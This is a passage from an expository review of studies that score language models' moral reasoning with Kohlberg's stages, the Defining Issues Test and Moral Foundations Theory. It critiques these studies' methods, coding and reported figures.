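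The psychologist Anne Colby worked with Kohlberg on a manual for scoring the transcripts. It treats the Heinz dilemma as a conflict between two issues, life and law. A scorer sorts the person's statements by issue and matches each one to a sample judgement that the manual assigns to a stage. The scorer can then combine the matches into a weighted average. If 60% of a person's reasoning matches stage 4 and 40% matches stage 3, the score is (60 × 4) + (40 × 3), or 360, on a scale from 100 to 500. The scale ends at 500 because the manual omits stage 6, for which Kohlberg's team had too few clear examples.

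Interviews take a long time and need trained scorers. In the 1970s the psychologist James Rest introduced a quicker alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). For each dilemma, respondents choose an action, rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four. Most of the considerations each represent one of Kohlberg's stages, though respondents don't know which. Tanmay and colleagues describe two other kinds: nonsense statements, which expose respondents who aren't reading for meaning, and "anti-establishment" statements, which condemn tradition and the existing social order. Neither kind counts towards the main score.

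Labelling free text from a chatbot is closer to Kohlberg's interview than giving the chatbot the DIT, which supplies the reasons. However, the free-text studies discussed below asked no follow-up questions, so they left out the part of the interview that tests whether a person can use a principle. Asking chatbots to estimate their own stages, as Neuman and colleagues did, is further from both methods.

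### The P-score and its random baseline

The DIT's main result is the P-score, which measures the importance a respondent gives to stages 5 and 6. A postconventional statement earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. The total is multiplied by 10. Suppose a respondent's first and third choices are postconventional and the other two are not:

P = 10 × (4 + 2) = 60

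The final score is the average over all the dilemmas.

If three of a dilemma's 12 statements are postconventional, a respondent who picks statements at random has an expected score of 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 3/12, or 25, because each of the four places has a 3 in 12 chance of going to a postconventional statement. With four such statements, the expected score is 33.33. Tanmay and colleagues used three dilemmas with three postconventional statements and six with four, which gives a random baseline of 30.56.

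Typical scores cited for people are about 20 in junior high school, 30 in senior high school, 40 to 46 among college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 among graduate students. The youngest group scores below the random baseline because they consistently prefer lower-stage considerations. A score of 30 is more ambiguous, since it could come from a teenager with definite views or a respondent choosing at random. Shuffling the statements and checking whether the same ones still rank highest can distinguish the two.

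### Results from 2023 and 2024

Tanmay and colleagues gave seven models five of the original DIT dilemmas and four they wrote themselves. They left out a sixth original dilemma, about a doctor and a suffering patient, because most of the models would not answer it. Each dilemma appeared in 48 versions, with the statements and the possible actions in different orders.

GPT-3 scored 29.84, close to the random baseline. It often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. GPT-4 scored 55.68, within the range for graduate students, and the other five models scored between the two. All seven models were superseded long ago. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 "clearly shows post-conventional moral reasoning abilities".

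The averages conceal large differences between dilemmas. GPT-4 scored 87.14 on a case about a school newspaper and 30.65 on one about an escaped prisoner. Scores for each dilemma appear in a follow-up by Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, and they make it possible to separate the original dilemmas from the new ones:

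| English P-scores | Five original dilemmas | Four new dilemmas | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| ChatGPT | 39.6 | 58.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 38.4 | 62.0 | 48.9 |
| Random choice | 28.3 | 33.3 | 30.6 |

GPT-4 did equally well on the original and new dilemmas, which is some evidence that it had not just memorised answers to the published test. ChatGPT and Llama 2 did much better on the new dilemmas, and the slightly higher random baseline explains only a small part of the gap. This affects the comparison with people, because the human norms come from the original test. On the original dilemmas alone, both models scored just below the range for average adults. The four new dilemmas, whose statements the researchers assigned to stages themselves, raised both models' scores above that range.

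Khandelwal and colleagues translated all nine dilemmas by machine into five other languages and had native speakers check them:

| P-score | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.3 | not tested |

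Scores were generally lowest in the languages for which the models probably had the least training text. In Hindi, ChatGPT did worse than the random baseline. A graduate student who took the test in a language she could barely read would also score badly, but her score would not show that her moral development had regressed. The P-score therefore depends partly on reading comprehension. Better comprehension might also explain much of the rise in scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4, since GPT-3 could not follow the full instructions and Tanmay and colleagues had to shorten them.

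In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, the psychologist Hyemin Han (2023) reports a smaller experiment that gave the May 2023 version of ChatGPT a simplified test once. Each question offers three reasons, one of them postconventional. ChatGPT chose the postconventional reason in 11 of 24 questions. Its score of 45.83 was above the 33.3 that random choice would average, and at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates. With only 24 questions, two different choices would have moved the score by more than 8 points. ChatGPT also changed both its verdict and its reasons on the escaped prisoner after Han had it read Martin Luther King's letter from Birmingham jail, so its stage depended on what else was in the conversation.

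### Claude and ChatGPT in August 2025

More recent DIT results come from Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, who tested four chatbots in the last week of August 2025. They used the DIT's second version, which has five new stories, and ran the whole test ten times on each chatbot. All four chatbots now have successors. These are the mean scores:

| Chatbot | Personal interest (stages 2 and 3) | Maintaining norms (stage 4) | P-score (stages 5 and 6) |
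|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 |

Each row adds up to 100, which suggests that no chatbot ranked a nonsense or anti-establishment statement in its top four. The test's own classification put all four chatbots in its most advanced category in every run. Han and Chua had no human comparison group. By the older norms for people, all four chatbots would be at or slightly above the level of graduate students, but those norms are for the first version of the test.

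The differences between the chatbots are small in practice, though several are statistically significant. The five stories have 50 ranking points in total, so each point is worth 2 on the P-score. Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 lower than Claude 4, which is less than the effect of replacing one second-ranked statement in one story. Han and Chua suggest that frequent alignment adjustments may have limited Claude 4.1, but they could not test this without access to its training. They also write that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher than both Claude models on personal interest, but in their table it has the lowest score of the four. The table is probably right, because another passage ranks the chatbots in the same order.

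### Answering as a radical would

Any high P-score is harder to interpret because some people can raise theirs by answering as someone else would. In *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation*, Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone (1983) had students take the DIT twice, once as themselves and once as someone with different politics. Moderate and right-wing students scored higher when they answered as a radical.

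These students raised their P-scores by pretending to be radicals, which should not have been possible if the P-score measured the highest stage a person could reach. Emler and his colleagues argued that differences in P-scores among adults partly express political identity. A student may fully understand an argument from rights and still give more weight to law and order. A defender of the test can reply that the students could imitate a radical only because they already understood postconventional arguments. This reply preserves the idea of a stage, but it implies that a person's ordinary P-score can understate their ability.

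The same result also gives reason to doubt high scores from chatbots. Post-training usually gives a model the character of a fair-minded, considerate assistant, and a respondent playing that character would rank rights and justice highly. The nonsense statements don't detect this, because someone playing a part still picks meaningful statements. From a P-score of 63, a researcher can learn which considerations the assistant character favours, but not whether the model could defend them or would rank them the same way in another role.

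### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues labelled free text instead. They tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and the much smaller Ministral 8B. Most of these now have successors. The dilemmas were Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise. The researchers asked for a direct answer, for step-by-step reasoning or for an answer in the role of a moral philosopher, and collected three answers to each combination. An LLM judge assigned the stages:

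| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human share, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of the human reference. Every model's average stage was between 5.00 and 6.00.

Larger models scored slightly higher. In the main analysis, size explained about 5% of the variation in stage (p = 0.003). Even this may overstate the evidence, because the 234 observations come from only 13 models, and answers from the same model are not independent. Kasat and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.52 between size and average stage, with p below 0.05. With 13 models, a conventional two-sided test requires a correlation of about 0.56 for significance at that level. DeepSeek R1, one of the largest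 models, averaged 5.33, the same as a Qwen coding model less than a twentieth of its size.

The prompts made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.15), and Kasat and colleagues conclude that postconventional reasoning is "baked in". But the average score rose from 5.20 when models answered directly to 5.61 when they answered as a philosopher, a large shift given that only one stage separates the highest- and lowest-scoring models. Nearly all the movement was between stages 5 and 6, so the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that none of the three prompts brought the models down to the conventional level.

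### Judges and the human baseline

No human coded any of the answers. To check the judge, Kasat and colleagues compared the average stages assigned by three models: GPT-4 (5.42), Claude Sonnet (5.47) and Llama 3 (5.35). Similar averages do not show that the judges agreed on individual answers, and all three may share tendencies from post-training. The judges' confidence was lower for answers they placed at stages 3 and 4 than for those at stages 5 and 6. A judge would be most likely to misplace conventional answers that use postconventional vocabulary, if there were any, and human labels for even 100 answers would have shown how often this happened.

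The human column of the table also has problems. Its percentages are round approximations, and Kasat and colleagues attribute them partly to the Moral Machine experiment. That experiment collected no reasons and assigned no stages, so it cannot supply a distribution of either.

A better source is *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), in which Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues followed a group of American boys into adulthood for about 20 years. As adults they reasoned mostly at stages 3 and 4, and stage 5 remained uncommon. The study therefore supports the broad contrast between models and people, but not the exact percentages. The 5% at stage 6 cannot come from that study, since its scoring had no stage 6. The measurements also differ, because trained scorers read long interviews with the men, while an LLM judge read single answers from the models and could assign any of the six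 stages. Since the participants were all American males, they are a narrow standard for "typical human" reasoning.

### Figures that do not fit together

The stage table implies an average of 5.12, but the paper's averages by model, dilemma, prompt and judge all come to about 5.4. The difference is more than a quarter of the range between models.

The share of stage 4 answers points to the same conflict. The stage table gives 10%, but a chart by model shows stage 4 answers from only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at about 11% each, which averages to less than 2% across the 13 models. The proportions in the chart are all consistent with 18 scored answers per model, so those two models apparently gave two stage 4 answers each. If the chart is correct, the postconventional share is about 98% rather than the headline figure of 86%. Postconventional language would dominate either way, but readers cannot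 tell which dataset the published percentages describe, so the small differences between models are hard to trust.

Kasat and colleagues also report that every model was extremely consistent across the six dilemmas. Their measure is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which in its simplest form is:

ICC = variation between models / (variation between models + variation within them)

An ICC near 1 means that models differ from one another far more than each one varies from dilemma to dilemma. The researchers report values above 0.90 for all 13 models, call this "near-robotic", and argue that a system whose output does not depend on the problem is not reasoning about it.

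High consistency would mean little here, because nearly all the answers have one of two labels, which leaves little room for scores to vary whatever is being measured. The reported values are also hard to reconcile with the other results. The models have similar averages, but most split their answers between stages 5 and 6, which should produce a low ICC. A rough estimate from the published averages is nearer 0.2 than 0.9. According to one of the paper's charts, the ICC of DeepSeek V3.1 is notably low, which contradicts the claim about every model. The method in the appendix also yields one coefficient for the whole group, and the paper does not explain how it produced a separate value for each model.

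Even if all the answers were at the same stage, that would not make them "logically indistinguishable", as the paper calls them. A judge could place two answers at stage 5 when one defends a patient's right to the truth and the other a starving family's claim to food. The models' choices also varied with the dilemma. They almost always broke the rule in the trolley, food and promise cases and followed it in the doctor case. On the DIT, where the score can vary more, GPT-4's results differed by 56 points between dilemmas.

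### Moral decoupling

Kasat and colleagues report that some models give justifications at stage 5 or 6 but choose actions more typical of stage 3 or 4, a gap they call *moral decoupling*. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Across all the models, the stage of the reasons and the choice of action were still strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1.

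In Kohlberg's theory, each stage can support either choice, so an action has no stage of its own for the reasoning to be inconsistent with. The charts in the paper nevertheless treat breaking the rule as the "principled" action and following it as the lower one. This fails for the doctor, though it may seem natural for Heinz, where the rule forbids theft and a life is at stake. The doctor could reason that a patient has a right to make informed decisions about her remaining life and must therefore hear the truth. The measure would count this postconventional argument for following the rule as decoupled, although it fully supports the choice.

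The doctor dilemma may account for part of the effect, because almost every model followed the rule there. The low gap for Qwen3-235B is also uninformative, because all its answers were at stage 6 and its actions could not vary with its stage. An answer would show a real mismatch if, for example, it argued at length that life outranks property and then told Heinz to respect the inventor's patent. To find such cases, a coder must check whether the stated reasons support the verdict, which a cross-tabulation of stages and actions cannot show.

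### When people did the coding

In the teacher study by Jiang and colleagues, human experts assigned the labels, and they did not find postconventional reasoning everywhere. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is preconventional, 2 conventional and 3 postconventional:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| QwQ 32B | 2.00 | 2.88 |
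| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |
| Claude 3.7 | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |

In English, five of the 14 models, including DeepSeek R1, scored about 2, and the other nine scored above 2.5. DeepSeek R1's reasoning was therefore conventional when it played an English-speaking teacher, but in the study by Kasat and colleagues it averaged 5.33 on Kohlberg's six stages, which is postconventional. The model does not, then, give postconventional answers in every setting, although the dilemmas, the assigned role and the coders all differed between the studies, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. A model playing a teacher may cite school policy because teachers have rules to apply, whereas a model discussing the Heinz dilemma would cite the value of life.

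The jump between languages is harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to cultural norms in the training data, but some scores look strange. DeepSeek V3 and QwQ 32B scored exactly 2.00 in all five categories of dilemma in English, which suggests that all 88 of their answers were conventional. Qwen3-235B with its reasoning mode off has identical scores in English and Chinese in all five categories, which could be a copying error. Jiang and colleagues also report that reasoning models scored significantly higher than others in English (p = 0.018), but applying the same test to the 14 published overall scores gives a p-value of about 0.3. The human coding makes this study a useful check on LLM judges, but someone should re-examine the underlying labels before relying on the difference between languages.

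### Stages without a childhood

In Kohlberg's theory, moral reasoning develops through the stages in order, without skipping any, and each stage reorganises the one before it. Researchers test this by interviewing the same people repeatedly over many years. Under the theory, a high stage in an adult is a sign that the person has passed through the earlier ones.

The nearest equivalent to a longitudinal study of a child's moral development would follow one language model through its saved training checkpoints and label its answers at each. Kasat and colleagues instead arranged different models by size and treated the differences between neighbours as stage transitions, including an apparent jump from stage 4 to stage 6. But Ministral 8B and Llama 3.3 were made by different companies, and one is not a later version of the other. The jump is therefore a difference between separate models and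 doesn't show that any model developed.

A study of checkpoints could still mislead, because a shift from "he would go to prison" in early checkpoints to the social contract in later ones might reflect only how common or how difficult each kind of sentence is in the training text. Successive versions of chatbots don't reliably score higher either. The July 2023 version of ChatGPT had a lower P-score than the December 2022 version, and Claude 4.1 had a lower one than Claude 4. A lasting fall from one stage to another would count against Kohlberg's theory if it happened in a person, but in a chatbot it may mean only that the developer changed the post-training.

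The distribution of Kohlberg stages across a model's answers cannot show whether the model used moral reasoning to produce them. Kasat and colleagues argue that if models had really developed moral reasoning, their answers should converge on stage 4, where most adults are. But a model trained on philosophy and legal argument might reason in the manner of those texts, just as a moral philosopher is likely to score higher than most adults. And if the models had matched the human distribution, a sceptic could have said that they were copying ordinary human prose.

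The stage labels remain useful without the idea of development. Researchers can use "Stage 5" simply to mean that an answer appeals to rights or a social contract, and compare how often different models give such answers. But comparing GPT-4 with a graduate student loses most of its meaning, because a P-score of 55 tends to go with long education and the experience it brings in people, and shows only that GPT-4 ranks the statements similarly.

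### Moral ventriloquism or a learned register

Kasat and colleagues explain their results as *moral ventriloquism*. They hypothesise that post-training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it, and they acknowledge that proving this would require evidence from inside the models.

They also concede that the argument may be circular. Kohlberg's top stages consist largely of appeals to principles such as rights and dignity, which developers may reward, so a high stage may just reflect the goals of post-training. As a partial answer, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they believe had less moral training. They say it used a sparser moral vocabulary and had a lower average stage than comparable general models. Its vocabulary was sparser, but its average stage of 5.33 was higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a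 general model of about the same size. The study also included no model from before post-training, the comparison the hypothesis most needs, and training type had no significant effect overall (p = 0.065).

A simpler reading is that the models write in a learned *register*, a style of language that suits an occasion, such as the one lawyers use in contracts. A chatbot given a classic moral dilemma writes about rights, dignity and competing principles because its training has linked that kind of question with that kind of answer. This explains the high stages in the study by Kasat and colleagues. It also fits the teacher study, since a change of role or language can call for a different register.

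Calling the style ventriloquism implies that the model has no reasoning of its own behind it. Calling it a register leaves that open, because a lawyer who writes in standard legal phrases may also be reasoning carefully about the case. People learn moral registers too, and the students who answered as radicals could use one on request. The labels in both free-text studies support the claim about style, but the claim that reasoning is absent rests mainly on the consistency and decoupling results, which are the weakest parts of the paper by Kasat and colleagues.

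They propose a more informative experiment, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded language supports the wrong action. A model that only follows the style should choose badly. Kohlberg's follow-up questions would make another good test. A model that tells Heinz to steal because any life outranks any property should say the same when the patient is a stranger rather than his wife, or explain what has changed. If it repeated the phrase about the value of life but could not apply it to the stranger, that would be evidence of ventriloquism that a stage label alone cannot provide.

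## The three frameworks applied to the same answers

Most of the studies so far used one framework each, with different models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. Neuman and colleagues used all three frameworks on a single set of chatbots. The first version of their paper, from January 2025, covered six models, and the revised version covers eight newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

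### What eight chatbots answered

Each model in the revised study answered seven questions about its own ethics and responded to five dilemmas. The questions covered topics such as the guidelines it follows, where its principles come from, and how the moral foundations and Kohlberg's stages apply to it. The dilemmas included the trolley problem, with its footbridge variant, and the Heinz case.

| Test | Result for the eight models |
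|---|---|
| Ranking the five foundations | All eight put care and fairness in the first two places |
| Placing themselves on Kohlberg's scale | Mainly stages 5 and 6 |
| Pulling the lever | Seven would pull it; Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | Only Gemini 2.5 Pro would push him |
| Heinz's theft | All eight excused it |

People are spread more widely over the stages, and stage 4 is the most common in the human distribution that Kasat and colleagues use. The models' self-placements are weak evidence that they reason at a higher level than people do, because chatbots will supply a figure for almost anything. In the companion study *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how much of their ethical logic came from pre-training and how much from post-training. The models gave estimates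 even though, as the researchers note, they are not equipped to calculate this. The average estimates for pre-training ranged from 55% to 73%, depending on the dilemma.

The abstract of the January 2025 version reports a "consequentialist emphasis" in the models' reasoning. The verdicts in the revised study don't fit a simple form of consequentialism, since most of the models would sacrifice one person by pulling a lever but not by pushing the person. The revised paper instead describes the models' ethics as "constrained pluralism". This phrase suits the verdicts because the models weigh outcomes, rights and duties together, and most of them reject some ways of bringing about the better outcome.

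Neuman and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. They describe what the models wrote, and they have not tested their view that post-training accounts for the differences between models. They also give no statistical estimates, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is larger than the variation between runs of one model.

Their other reservation is that the dilemmas are famous. The companion study addressed this in April 2025 with six newly written dilemmas, on subjects such as a refugee in danger and a risky operation on a child. The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek R1, still mostly agreed. They were unanimous on one dilemma, had one dissenter on three and two on another, and split four to three on a survival story called "The Starving Outpost". Their agreement on the classic cases therefore probably does not come only from repeating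 published answers. But the new stories use familiar structures, such as sacrificing one life to save many, which a model could recognise without having seen the story.

### One refusal, two coders

The foundation rankings and stage placements in the revised study came from direct questions, whereas the verdicts came from the dilemmas. Applying all three frameworks to one piece of text is a different exercise. Take this invented answer to the footbridge case:

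"I would not push the man. Five deaths are worse than one, but he has a right not to be used as a tool for saving other people. If bystanders could kill whenever it would save more lives, nobody could trust the people standing next to them."

The first sentence gives the verdict but no reason, so it should get no label, although a coder who thinks of refusal as the deontological choice may be tempted to give it one.

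The second sentence is consequentialist in form and belongs to the care domain. It has no clear Kohlberg stage, because it compares outcomes without showing what kind of justification supports the comparison. An interviewer would have asked why. The sentence also counts against the verdict, so one careful coder could label it because the model raised the consideration, while another could leave it out because the model set it aside.

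The third sentence is the easiest to code. It is deontological, and its concern with rights puts it under fairness. A coder who focuses on the word "right" will choose stage 5, while one who focuses on the idea that nobody may be used as a tool will choose stage 6.

The fourth sentence has two reasonable interpretations. If it is a prediction that people would lose trust in one another and public life would suffer, then it is consequentialist, its most likely foundation is care, and its focus on social order suggests stage 4. If it is a test of principle, under which an act is wrong when nobody could accept a rule that permitted it, then it is deontological, its foundation is fairness, and its reliance on what people could agree on suggests stage 5.

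Two careful coders could therefore produce these results:

| | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | Consequentialist, care, no stage | Not coded, because the model set it aside |
| Third sentence | Deontological, fairness, stage 5 | Deontological, fairness, stage 6 |
| Fourth sentence | Consequentialist, care, stage 4 | Deontological, fairness, stage 5 |
| Consequentialist share of rationales | 67% | 0% |
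| Care share of rationales | 67% | 0% |
| Postconventional share of staged rationales | 50% | 100% |

When every rationale counts equally, coder A gets +0.33 on the CDGAP scale and coder B gets −1, though neither has made a mistake.

A codebook could settle the disputes over the second and fourth sentences with rules on whether rejected considerations count and how to code "what if everyone did it?" arguments. It would need another rule to separate stage 5 from stage 6 in the third sentence. Even if the coders then agreed on everything, the rule for the fourth sentence would still be a guess about what the model meant. The researcher could get better evidence by asking the model whether the push would be acceptable if nobody ever found out. If the model answered yes, the fourth sentence was probably about the loss of trust. If it answered no and repeated that such a rule would be unacceptable,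 the second interpretation would be more plausible.

### What the frameworks add to one another

A second framework is useful when it separates answers that the first one groups together. One person might refuse to push the man because he is her brother, another because the law forbids killing, and a third because nobody may be used as a tool. All three reasons are deontological, but Moral Foundations Theory classifies them as loyalty, authority and fairness respectively.

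Kohlberg's scheme adds little in this example because it would put the three reasons at stage 3, stage 4 and stage 5 or 6, which could be roughly guessed from their foundations. It adds more when two reasons share a foundation. "If I push him, someone may do the same to me" and "he has the same claim to life as anyone else" can both count as fairness, because that foundation covers both reciprocity and rights, but the first is a stage 2 argument and the second is stage 5 or 6.

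Each framework also misses some answers that another can classify. "I would go to prison" expresses no moral foundation, but Kohlberg's scheme has a stage for avoiding punishment. "A decent man would not do it" is neither consequentialist nor deontological, but its concern with being a good person fits Kohlberg's stage 3.

The frameworks overlap most in the language of rights. Neuman and colleagues use the word "rights" in their definitions of deontology, fairness and stage 5, so "he has a right not to be used" gets all three labels because of one word. The definitions are defensible, since rights matter to all three theories. But chatbots often write about rights, and a researcher who finds that a model is deontological, values fairness and reasons at stage 5 may have counted the same habit of wording three times.

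### Three labels and one piece of evidence

A reader could mistake the three labels for separate findings that confirm one another. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, cites Neuman and colleagues among "converging evidence" that models have a rationalist, consequentialist and harm-avoidant profile that often prioritises fairness. It also warns that such results do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. Convergence is persuasive when each result could have come out differently while the others stayed the same, which is often not the case for labels taken from the same words.

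A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has a stable tendency to argue from rights or produced the argument by chance in one answer. Assume that the two possibilities start out equally likely, and that each of the three labels is three times as likely if the tendency is real. If the labels were independent, the researcher could multiply:

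odds = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1

That is a probability of about 96%. But if the word "right" determines all three labels, the second and third add nothing once the first is known:

odds = 1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 to 1

The probability is then 75%. Real cases usually fall between the two, because knowing one label narrows the options for the others but doesn't always determine them.

The coders' mistakes can also be linked. In the footbridge answer, one decision about the fourth sentence changed the labels for form, foundation and stage. If coder A misread that sentence, all three labels are wrong, but because they agree with one another, the error looks like a well-supported result.

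The companion study offers a rare chance to look for this problem in real data. Neuman and colleagues had GPT-4o read all seven models' answers to the six new dilemmas, including its own, and score the emphasis on each foundation and each Kohlberg stage from 0 to 100. These are five of the 11 scores for each model:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
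| Claude 3.5 | 88 | 92 | 88 | 82 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 92 |
| Gemini 2 | 82 | 87 | 84 | 79 | 90 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 83 | 88 | 83 | 78 | 91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81 | 86 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| Perplexity | 80 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 84 | 81 | 76 | 88 |

For six of the seven models, the fairness score is exactly five points above the care score, and the stage 1 score is exactly five points above the stage 2 score. For Claude 3.5, both gaps differ from five by one point. Assessing each quality separately would be very unlikely to produce such regular gaps.

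The scores for stages 1 and 6 also rise together, with a correlation of about 0.95 across the seven models. Stage 1 is the avoidance of punishment and stage 6 is universal principle, so a model that relied more on one would normally be expected to rely less on the other, but Claude 3.5 scores highest on both. In the researchers' averages of foundation scores and of stage scores, the same four models came top in the same order: Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2 and LLaMA 3.1.

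The most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer affects every score it gets. GPT-4o also rated the overall quality of the answers, and those ratings correlate at about 0.95 with the average stage scores. Another possibility is that richer answers do mention more of everything. Length alone is probably not the reason, since Neuman and colleagues report that controlling for word counts did not significantly alter the quality rankings. Under either explanation, the foundation scores and the stage scores rank the models in mostly the same order.

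GPT-4o's written explanations also mix the frameworks. Its explanations of both the foundation scores and the stage scores describe Perplexity's answers as "more utilitarian", although utilitarianism belongs to neither framework.

A scoring formula can create the opposite kind of dependence. *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (Mahajan, 2025) scored 90 answers from three open models, QwQ, DeepSeek R1 32B and Gemma 3 27B, on eleven ethical dimensions, including deontology, autonomy and justice. Software compared each sentence with three to five standard statements of each dimension, then added a keyword score with a weight of 0.4. It divided the results by their total, so the eleven shares added up to 1. A rise in one share therefore lowers the combined share of the others, even if the model discusses them just as much.

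Mahajan measures the breadth of an answer by its entropy, which is higher when the shares are more evenly spread:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of each dimension. Entropy is 0 for an answer that matches only one dimension and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, for one that matches three equally. The maximum for eleven dimensions is about 3.46. Mahajan takes high entropy to suggest more nuanced or integrative reasoning. But a single sentence about rights could match deontology, autonomy and justice together, which would raise the entropy without adding a second consideration. The keyword list for deontology includes rights-based terms, and Mahajan acknowledges that the constructs overlap.

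Overlap between labels can also come from the subject rather than the codebook. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Morality* (Wheeler and Laham, 2016) examined how people's use of deontological, consequentialist and emotive justifications varies with the moral foundation at issue. To study this as a fact about people, researchers must identify the foundation without looking at the justification, which Wheeler and Laham could do because the violation itself supplied the foundation. If a coder takes both labels from the same sentence, an association between them may reflect only how the labels are defined.

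Studies of chatbots could use the same design, using the scenario to set the foundation and coding only the form of the reply. Where all the labels must come from the reply, a different coder could apply each framework without seeing the other labels. One coder's misreading would then not affect all three, though the coders would still be reading the same words. Researchers could also reword the answer to test whether a label depends on vocabulary. "Nobody may use him as a tool" makes nearly the same argument as "he has a right not to be used as a tool", so a label that disappears when the word "right" is removed probably depended on that word.

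Verdicts provide more independent evidence, because a model can rank care first and still either endorse or reject pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma. In the revised study by Neuman and colleagues, all eight models ranked care and fairness in the top two places, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro would push him.

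## Whether stated reasons stay consistent and match choices

Even if every coder labels a model's refusal to push the man off the footbridge as deontological, the label is poor evidence that the model values rights. The model might choose to push him if the researcher reworded the case, disregard rights when carrying out a task, or have refused for a reason it didn't state.

A label therefore has to pass three tests before it can support a claim about a model's values. The model's profile must stay stable under changes that make no moral difference. The concerns that the model endorses in general must appear in its judgements and actions. Its stated reasons must also help to produce its verdict, a property called faithfulness. A model could pass all three tests without holding the value, but failing any of them weakens the inference from label to value.

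### Three prompts from one theory

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) examined whether models contradict themselves within a single ethical theory. The researchers wrote four dilemmas, about lying to a mother with dementia, dividing a library budget, choosing between two hospital programmes and dismissing a remorseful employee. For each dilemma they wrote three prompts in the language of duties, three in that of outcomes and three in that of character, without naming any theory. Three small open models answered the prompts. Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or forbidden. The researchers then compared the three answers to each set of prompts, two at a time.

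The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the dementia case with prompts about duty, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Converting all the published rates into counts gives a lower total:

| Language of the prompts | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Outcomes | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
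| Character | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

Overall, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

The prompts also differ in more than their wording. One prompt about the mother says that lying to her violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and asks whether this is morally correct. Another says that telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect her, and asks the same question. The two prompts concern opposite acts and appeal to different duties, so a sensible person might stress different things in reply.

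Llama 3.1 gave hedged answers to both, each sympathetic to the lie. In one, it said the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and in the other, on weighing honesty against the need to protect her and on the long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues found a mismatch because only the second answer, once translated into logic, contained an obligation to weigh these things. Most readers would find the two answers compatible. The researchers acknowledge that their translation may lose nuance, and here it seems to have created a conflict that isn't in the original answers.

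### A foul smell before a dilemma

Adding an irrelevant detail gives a cleaner test. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One text might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties. In their main test, they put the text just before an unrelated dilemma, with the word "Later" in between.

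Each dilemma offered two actions. In 687 of them one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. Another 680 were real dilemmas. The score was the probability that the model gave to the action that followed a moral rule, as a share of the probability it gave to the two actions together:

score = p(follows the rule) / [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)]

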